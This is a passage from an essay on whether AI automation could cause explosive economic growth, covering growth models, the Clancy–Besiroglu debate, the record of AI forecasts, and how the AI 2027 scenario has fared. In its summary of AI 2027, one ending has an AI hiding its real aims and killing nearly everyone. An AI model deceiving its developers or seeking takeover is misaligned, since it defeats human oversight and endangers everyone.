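The best available estimate for the United States is far below that, at about 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take it from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It applies to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and machinery. At this ratio, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 25%. That funds only 25% more research, which raises technology by about another 7%, and further gains soon dwindle.

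Falling research productivity is therefore a serious objection to the simplest story, in which AI improves technology, technology improves AI and nothing else changes. One reply is that the ratio may be much higher for AI software than for the whole economy. That could be true, but the software ratio would have to be measured separately. Erdil and Besiroglu instead accept the estimate of 0.32 and add a second feedback loop.

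### When workers become something a company can build

The second loop works through investment. In ordinary growth models, each added machine brings a smaller gain because there are only so many people to run the machines. If AI could run them, businesses could use their profits to build both the machines and the AI that operates them. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found that many models designed to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour this well.

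Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^b, where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines (including AI workers), and b measures how much output rises when K does. If output doubles, the economy has the resources to double both K and research. Doubling K adds b doublings of output, and doubling research adds 0.32 of a doubling. If b + 0.32 is more than 1, each round of growth is larger than the one before and growth explodes.

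That requires b to be above 0.68. Many economists would set it at 1, because a firm that builds an exact copy of a factory, with the same machines and AI staff, should double its output. But nobody can copy land, and the energy supply may be slow to expand. Growth still explodes if such limits lower b to 0.75, which makes the sum 1.07, but not if they lower it to 0.6, which makes the sum 0.92. No one has measured b under these conditions, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers.

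Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that growth could exceed 30% a year with no new ideas at all, provided AI workers are cheap enough. An AI system that does the work of one person must cost no more than:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations per second, which put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, and Western countries have saved about that much in the past.

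This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which is very uncertain. If an AI worker needed three times as much computing power, the economy would have to save 43% of its output. If it needed ten times as much, the economy would have to save all of its output. The calculation could also be too pessimistic, since it assumes that hardware never gets cheaper.

### How likely the models' authors think it is

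Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability at 30% if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing.

Experts were far more doubtful in the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find. All of them were 90% sure that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year, and their average estimate was 2.1%. Davidson pointed out that they rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10, and that they were shown growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI. They also were not asked directly about explosive growth. The survey is good evidence of what economists expect by default, but weaker evidence of what they would say after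 considering machines that can do all human work.

Most of the papers Davidson found projecting world output to 2100 also assume steady technological progress, so they can't show that AI will leave the pace unchanged. He thought other models, which explain steady growth instead of assuming it, do give some reason to expect growth to stay steady or slow down. For the near future he put more weight on the steady growth of the past 150 years, because the data are better than for earlier periods, but he gave the acceleration of the past 10,000 years increasing weight the further ahead he looked.

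Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. These include regulation, scarce inputs, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and a preference for human-made goods. They complain that many objectors never say how much growth their obstacle would still allow. For example, the fact that energy is finite doesn't show whether it would cap growth at 5% a year or at 50%. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against high confidence in that estimate because it takes economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

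Davidson wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, which also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and he gave them feedback on it. But the economist Matt Clancy, one of the most persistent sceptics about explosive growth, was a research fellow there too.

### Several loops at once

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself may still produce explosive growth when it is joined to another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers.

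Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doubling of software quality leads, through further research, to 0.8 of another doubling in software and 0.3 of a doubling in chips. Suppose also that a doubling in chips leads to 0.8 of another doubling in chips and 0.3 of a doubling in software. Either feedback loop alone would fade, because each doubling would lead to less than one more. But if both technologies double together, each then gains 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 further doublings, and progress accelerates.

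Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years.

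The six years begin only once AI has taken over software research completely, so a forecaster still has to estimate when that will happen. The simulation also assumes that recent trends in AI progress are a good guide to how research would respond to a vast increase in effort.

In an essay, the research group Forethought estimated the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration at about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The essay drew on mathematical work that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the paper's authors, had not yet published. By these estimates, the loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the one that needs new factories, which take years to build. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no factory, but even people who take the idea seriously give it only about even odds.

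### Tasks that stay slow

If a research project takes ten months and AI learns to do nine months of the work instantly, the project still takes one month. That is a tenfold speed-up, and no amount of extra intelligence can speed it up further. In general, if AI takes over a share f of the work that has to happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 / (1 − f). Automating half the work can at most double the speed, while automating 99% can increase it up to a hundredfold.

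Clancy and Besiroglu debated obstacles like these in *The Great Inflection?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in 2023. Clancy used a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing a technology requires completing every one of many different tasks. If machines take over half the tasks and the people who used to do them retrain for the others, twice as many people work on each remaining task and progress is twice as fast.

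But suppose machines take over only 1% of the tasks each year, while every task needs 1% more hours because ideas are getting harder to find. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2% a year. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, yet American growth hardly changed. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

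Besiroglu replied that digital workers would still add something after they had finished the easy tasks. He estimated that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, increasing the number of digital workers tenfold would have the same effect as doubling every human input, and that chip makers could support that increase. He thought output could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold, even if AI could never do the other 25%.

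If work has to happen in sequence, automating 75% of it gives at most a fourfold speed-up. Whether the speed-up is fourfold or a hundredfold depends mainly on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. A firm with good designs but too few builders might design houses that need less building, or it might wait for the builders. Nobody has measured how much substitution would be possible in an economy where AI did most of the thinking.

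The pace of automation matters too. If output rises a hundredfold over 20 years, it grows about 26% a year, but if the same rise takes a century, it grows less than 5% a year. Besiroglu expected the change to be fast, because the computing power used to train AI had been doubling every six months and one general system could take over many tasks at once. Older machines each automated one small job and often required a firm to reorganise around them. Clancy answered that the enormous increase in AI computing had not yet sped up economic growth.

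Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since fitted a model of this kind to several decades of data on automation. They call the slow tasks "weak links" in their 2026 paper. According to the blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), which is critical of the paper, Jones and Tonetti found that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. An extra 4% by 2040 adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

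Their model uses data from past automation, which makes it less speculative than one built on guesses about future machines. But it assumes that past automation is a good guide to AI, which Besiroglu disputes. The historical pace will be too slow if AI can learn most tasks without a separate invention for each, though it may be about right if each new job still needs its own data, equipment and trial period.

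Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" but doubted that any single one would be enough to prevent an explosion. They included crops that take months to grow, diseases that take years to progress and jobs that a machine could learn only at the speed of a human apprentice. Besiroglu suggested that researchers could get around many of these delays by simulating cars, rockets and chips on computers, and by running experiments in parallel. A rocket company, for example, could launch a hundred designs at once, which would be wasteful but which a much richer economy could afford.

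Running experiments in parallel should shorten some delays more easily than others. Engineers could test a hundred rocket designs in one afternoon by launching a hundred rockets, but adding patients to a one-year drug trial can't show what the drug does after ten years. Clancy considered many of Besiroglu's replies speculative, and they are, but it is also speculative to claim that there will always be enough hard-to-automate tasks to hold growth near 2%.

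### From better AI to a larger economy

Even if AI research accelerated sharply, the rest of the economy would not necessarily keep up. A speaker in a debate on the podcast Bankless said that AI changes the economy in four stages. Researchers first invent a new ability, and companies turn it into products. Users then learn how to fit those products into their work. Business models, laws and social norms adapt last, and this stage is the slowest. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the same argument.

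The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence that AI had been widely adopted beyond coding. He said AI still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that employment in customer service had barely changed. This evidence is about mid-2026 systems, so it can't show how quickly firms would adopt AI that needed no supervision.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think the predicted explosion in its abilities has already begun. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable forecast, because new technology affects GDP only after long delays.

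They contrast this with forecasts by insiders. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. Over 15 years, growth of 4.5% a year would nearly double an economy, while growth of 30% would make it about 50 times larger.

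Growth can also stay modest because the sectors that AI improves most may shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose a service uses a tenth of all resources, and AI makes it free to produce. If people wanted no more of it than before, moving those resources to the rest of the economy would raise output there by only about 11%, once. Clancy expected something like this to happen in industries that face no barriers to using AI. Besiroglu answered that high prices in the remaining industries would attract investors, who would then try to automate those industries too.

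Regulation could slow things further. Besiroglu noted that the cost of training a given AI model was falling by about 60% a year, or ten-thousandfold over a decade. A government trying to stop people from building powerful AI would soon have to watch almost everyone with a computer. But much of the regulation on Clancy's list applies to using a technology rather than building it, and cheaper training wouldn't remove the need for a medical licence or shorten a clinical trial.

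Slow adoption is a much weaker objection to recursive self-improvement inside an AI company. The company can give its own researchers a new model on the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. It needs wider adoption mainly so that customers pay for the next generation of chips. In the terms of the 2026 paper, slow adoption weakens the economic loop but leaves most of the software loop intact. AI abilities could therefore improve very fast for some years while official growth figures looked almost normal.

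### Why neither side persuades the other

People keep debating the same numbers because small changes in them produce very different results. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.75 turns a slowdown into an explosion, and automating 99% of sequential work instead of 90% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. Critics who call these models abstract can accept all the mathematics and still object that nobody knows the values that decide the outcome.

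The estimates that came out of this work in 2021 and 2023 differ accordingly.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Growth above 30% this century, given sufficiently advanced AI | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Widespread automation and then explosive growth this century | About 50% |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | Ten times the usual growth for at least a decade, given AI that does most or all human tasks | 65% |
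| Clancy, 2023 | The same as Besiroglu | 10–20% |

Besiroglu's two figures are consistent, because he put the chance of developing such AI this century at about 80%, and 80% of 65% is 52%. Clancy and Besiroglu used the same definition and had read the same literature, yet Besiroglu's probability was three to six times as high as Clancy's. By the end of their exchange, Besiroglu was defending a range of 25% to 75%, which is still above Clancy's estimate.

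Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose author took the sceptical side in the 2023 debate, argues that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to change their minds much when they hear them. They are left with their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which the essay uses as an example, growth passes 20% and rises toward infinity under some assumptions and continues as before under others.

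A model like that can't change a reader's mind much. If someone tried a hundred plausible combinations of values and half of them led to an explosion, a reader who already expected one would choose those fifty and a sceptic would choose the rest. Both could use the model to see what they were assuming, but not to find out whose assumptions were right.

Clancy made the related point in 2023 that every growth model leaves out most of the economy. Economists try to leave out only what doesn't matter, and they check this against the growth they have observed, which in rich countries has been around 2% a year. At 20% or 30%, an omission that was harmless before might become decisive, and nobody would have noticed it. This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of explosive growth, and equally to distrust precise forecasts that growth will remain at 2% after machines can do everything people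 do, because that is also far outside experience.

Besiroglu answered that growth has accelerated before, first after farming began and again with industrialization, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year. Clancy agreed that an explosion was therefore possible. But those Asian countries were catching up with richer ones, and electricity and computers transformed daily life without visibly changing the American growth rate.

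Public arguments give the models more authority than the modelers claim for them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes beliefs common among people who work on AI and AI safety, including that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps with unprecedented economic growth. The essay links to Davidson's 2021 report for the claim about growth. The report supports the possibility of such growth, but it covers the whole period to 2100 and gives no reason to expect the change soon. A reader who doesn't open the report could easily mistake its conditional 30% estimate for a finding.

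As with Roodman's model, the date of automation has to come from another source. Patel reports that in November 2026 Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 review, had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

Better evidence may still narrow the disagreement. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. It traces the gap to three assumptions and argues that each already implies testable predictions. If so, forecasts need not depend only on the starting beliefs described in *Asterisk*, though tests on the economy of 2026 will provide better evidence about the next few years than about a fully automated world.

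### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

The most direct test would be to watch whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. METR attempted this from outside the company in its November 2026 report, and estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

A doubling of speed is a large effect, but it is consistent with both sides of the argument. If AI did half of the sequential work instantly, the formula for slow tasks would give a doubling, and the pace would stay there until AI learned some of the remaining tasks. The pace could also double in the early stage of an explosion, when each improvement has begun to make the next one easier.

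Handing research to AI gives a company a boost that it can't repeat once AI does all the work. To tell whether the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to know whether the time between improvements keeps getting shorter after that point, with the same number of people and chips. A company that buys more chips every year will seem to accelerate even if the loop is weak, so researchers have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more spending. Existing figures could also underestimate the loop, because people still do part of the research and slow down the rest.

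METR's estimate can't settle this. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning about AI's share of the acceleration, which is a necessary input to the growth models. OpenAI reported a small increase in pace, which makes it less likely that every leading company had already passed the threshold. Anthropic may still have been further ahead, found a temporary source of quick gains, or measured its progress differently.

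## Have the enthusiasts' forecasts been too fast?

Sceptics often answer forecasts of AGI by pointing out that AI researchers made similar ones decades ago and were wrong. In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell in 1958, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

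Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the old predictions for Open Philanthropy and read them in context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but some of the most quoted examples make it look more extreme than it was. Simon, for instance, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date this to a 1965 book, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the rest of the passage, Simon predicted that people would keep operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unusual problems and serving customers face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage in those jobs. So his economic forecast was fairly modest, but his technical forecast, taken literally, was wrong by decades.

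Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", which was also far too early. A more extreme prediction attributed to him is too doubtful to count. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although one of Shakey's researchers said they had never demonstrated it for him. Minsky later said that at the time he thought intelligent machines might take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest record of that view Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, so nobody can be sure what Minsky expected in 1970.

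It is also unclear how many researchers shared the optimism. Most early AI papers don't include predicted dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. About three in five were therefore too early, but nearly three-quarters expected it to take more than 20 years.

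The failures made researchers more careful. After about 1973, few experts predicted human-level AI in the medium term. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that copied a specialist's decisions. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against promising too much again.

Little of the early optimism came from the Bay Area. Simon and Newell worked in Pittsburgh, Minsky near Boston and Rosenblatt in Buffalo. I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, was British. The main exception was the AI project John McCarthy founded at Stanford in 1963. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that the project aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

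Researchers can clearly arrive at short timelines without San Francisco's influence. But the early AI scientists resembled today's insiders in other ways, since they were few, many knew one another, and the military funded much of their work. Their record can't show whether their optimism came from doing the research or from belonging to a small, well-funded circle.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

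Two popular theories explain why people might give early dates for AI. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The other is that they always put it about twenty years away, which is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough off that they will have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested both theories on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the first theory. The data fit the second theory better. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, and the 15 that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

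The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "is this person an expert?" recorded how each prediction had been justified. As a result, five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

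When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, experts and laypeople did give different dates. People working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. Half of this last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, and most of the dates had not yet passed, so the comparison couldn't show which group was more accurate.

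The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Contractors working with MIRI assembled it, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, the futurists who gathered around the Extropians' mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Someone who uses it to test whether the Bay Area community is unusually optimistic is partly comparing that community with itself.

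### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

Forecasters have now spent several years predicting AI test results a year or two ahead, which provides a better record to examine. The direction of their errors has changed over that time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Language models then improved suddenly, and how good they became in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, forecasters of every kind underestimated scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

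AI researchers have predicted some milestones too late and others too early. In 2016 they forecast dates for a list of milestones, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared with events. They expected AI to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert by 2026, but according to the article, it did so in 2022. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but none had done so by the time of the comparison.

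Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) makes the strongest case that forecasts have recently been too slow. This conclusion favors Todd's earlier view, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also publishes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel had forecast lower scores than he did.

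Todd attributes part of his error to how scores rise. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a model's score doubles every few months, four more doublings take it from 4% to 64%. Someone who saw a gain of two percentage points and expected another two would badly underestimate the model's progress.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which matches Todd's number. But Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can match a wrong answer key only by luck, so the corrections may account for some of the later rise in scores.

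Epoch AI reported on a survey whose participants underestimated some kinds of AI progress in 2025 and overestimated others. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%.

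METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task at which an AI system still succeeds 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To find it, METR has the system attempt tasks of various lengths and estimates how its success rate falls as they get longer. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the more familiar 50% horizon. For the early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, METR put the 80% horizon at about three hours and the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

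Todd says most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. This is a smaller failure than it sounds. METR published the Mythos result while LEAP's survey was still open, so the panel missed a recent development more than it misjudged the next eight months.

Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. In August, press reports put Anthropic above $65 billion and OpenAI above $40 billion, so his total is plausible. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

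The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Mathematicians have not yet validated the claim, and Todd expects validation could take several years. If the claim holds, the researchers' date was about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

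### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders, by contrast, have mostly predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant September 2025 at the latest. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scored dozens of such claims, judged him "probably wrong" but thought the true figure might be quite high. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Even at his own company, Anthropic, Claude was writing just over 80% of the code in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. His forecast was therefore at least eight months too early if he meant Anthropic's code, and further off if he meant all programmers' code, though nobody has good data on how far.

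Sam Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that during the year "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026) and that they might materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, which seems right for the second half. Programming agents did find paying users in 2025, but there is little sign that they changed companies' output that year. Altman also wrote only "may", without saying how likely he thought it was, so he would deserve little credit or blame whatever happened.

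Geoffrey Hinton made the most famous of these wrong forecasts in 2016, long before the current boom. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is now a shortage.

Hinton combined a claim about what AI could do with advice about jobs. The number of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but not how well AI reads scans. A guest on Mounk's podcast said that radiologists spend only about 30% of their time looking at scans. If AI did all of that work and nothing else changed, the same radiologists could handle about 43% more patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that.

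Lesser-known enthusiasts also missed. Aidan McLau of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, he was off by about nine months, while the typical researcher was off by almost three decades. But in hindsight it is easy to find an enthusiast who was nearly right. Sceptics have also had successes. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would be able to do more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

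| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning outperforms radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | 17.3% more radiologists by 2023 than in 2014 | Too fast on jobs |
| Researchers in 2016: AI folds laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | Not achieved when Asterisk checked | Too fast |
| Researchers in 2016: AI beats experts on open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022, in Asterisk's judgment | Too slow |
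| 2025 survey: 40% on FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| 2025 survey: 60% on OSWorld | End of 2025 | 72.6% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Just over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too fast |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | Agents in use, little visible change in output | Too fast on output |
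| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| LEAP: 80% time horizon of about three hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Researchers in 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, awaiting validation | Far too slow, if the claim holds |

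Todd suggests that anyone who assumed company leaders' six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This rule fits Amodei's forecast if he meant Anthropic's code. But Todd worked it out after seeing the results, and it only covers promises of a few months. Elon Musk once predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that date has since slipped. A reader of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* made a similar point about Amodei, who said in 2023 that AI much like AGI was two to three years away and seemed to be saying the same 20 months later.

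### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* offers the most detailed test of a fast forecast. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, and Kokotajlo had already published a forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Alexander's post *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a reader who didn't check the date might take the 2021 forecast for a slightly garbled history of the following four years, though this is praise from a co-author.

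The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025, publicly available AI agents can order a burrito but often fail, while specialised agents begin to change programming and research. In 2026, OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own work, and China's government combines the country's AI projects to catch up. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by about the end of that year it has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing with an AI that is hiding its real aims, and the AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

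*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Flaws in the test may explain some of that gap. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later checked 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138 had faulty checks that reject correct answers.

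Actual progress fell furthest behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors published the scenario before METR's trial found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and they later came to think their starting estimate had been too high. They now estimate that AI was about as helpful at the end of 2025 as they had once believed it was at the start of that year. They told a reader of the grading that this arguably makes the scenario's score unfairly harsh, since AI had improved a good deal over the year.

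They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied. Whether the prediction succeeded depends on whether a reader judges it by the graph or the model.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75%, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. The new figure isn't directly comparable with February's, because they had dropped predictions that had already come due, such as the 2025 test scores. They also listed clear misses. China had not, as far as they could tell, consolidated its AI projects, and a survey they had chosen to track public interest in AI showed no increase.

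The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 will be a harder test.

| Measure | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Above $65 billion (Anthropic, July) |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion (sought by OpenAI, September) |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | 1.9 times | About 1.7 times (authors' reading of METR's report on Anthropic, November) |
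| 80% time horizon for coding | About three working weeks | About three hours (Mythos preview, April) |

The time horizon is far behind. Three working weeks are 120 hours, about 39 times the Mythos figure, or more than five further doublings. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate it would reach three weeks in early 2028. METR has not published figures for the newest models, so the gap may have shrunk, and the scenario's model assumes that the doublings get faster. Still, a good score so far offers limited reassurance, because the scenario's early stretch looks much like an ordinary trend and its most disputed claims are all about 2027.

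These authors publish a spreadsheet of every prediction, but grading their own forecasts still leaves room for bias, because they chose what to predict, how to measure it and how to average the results. In February, however, they chose the less flattering of two averages. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead.

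One of the scenario's authors wrote in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he thought there was about a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore wouldn't mean his forecast had failed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the project's timelines, had expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, and that disagreement is still unresolved.

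### Better AI in much the same economy

In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania separated two predictions that people in the AI industry make: that AI will get much better very fast, and that it will transform the world. He thinks they have clearly been right about the first, but about the second he asked, "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

Thompson notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did find in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes studies in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That timing fits rising interest rates better than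 AI.

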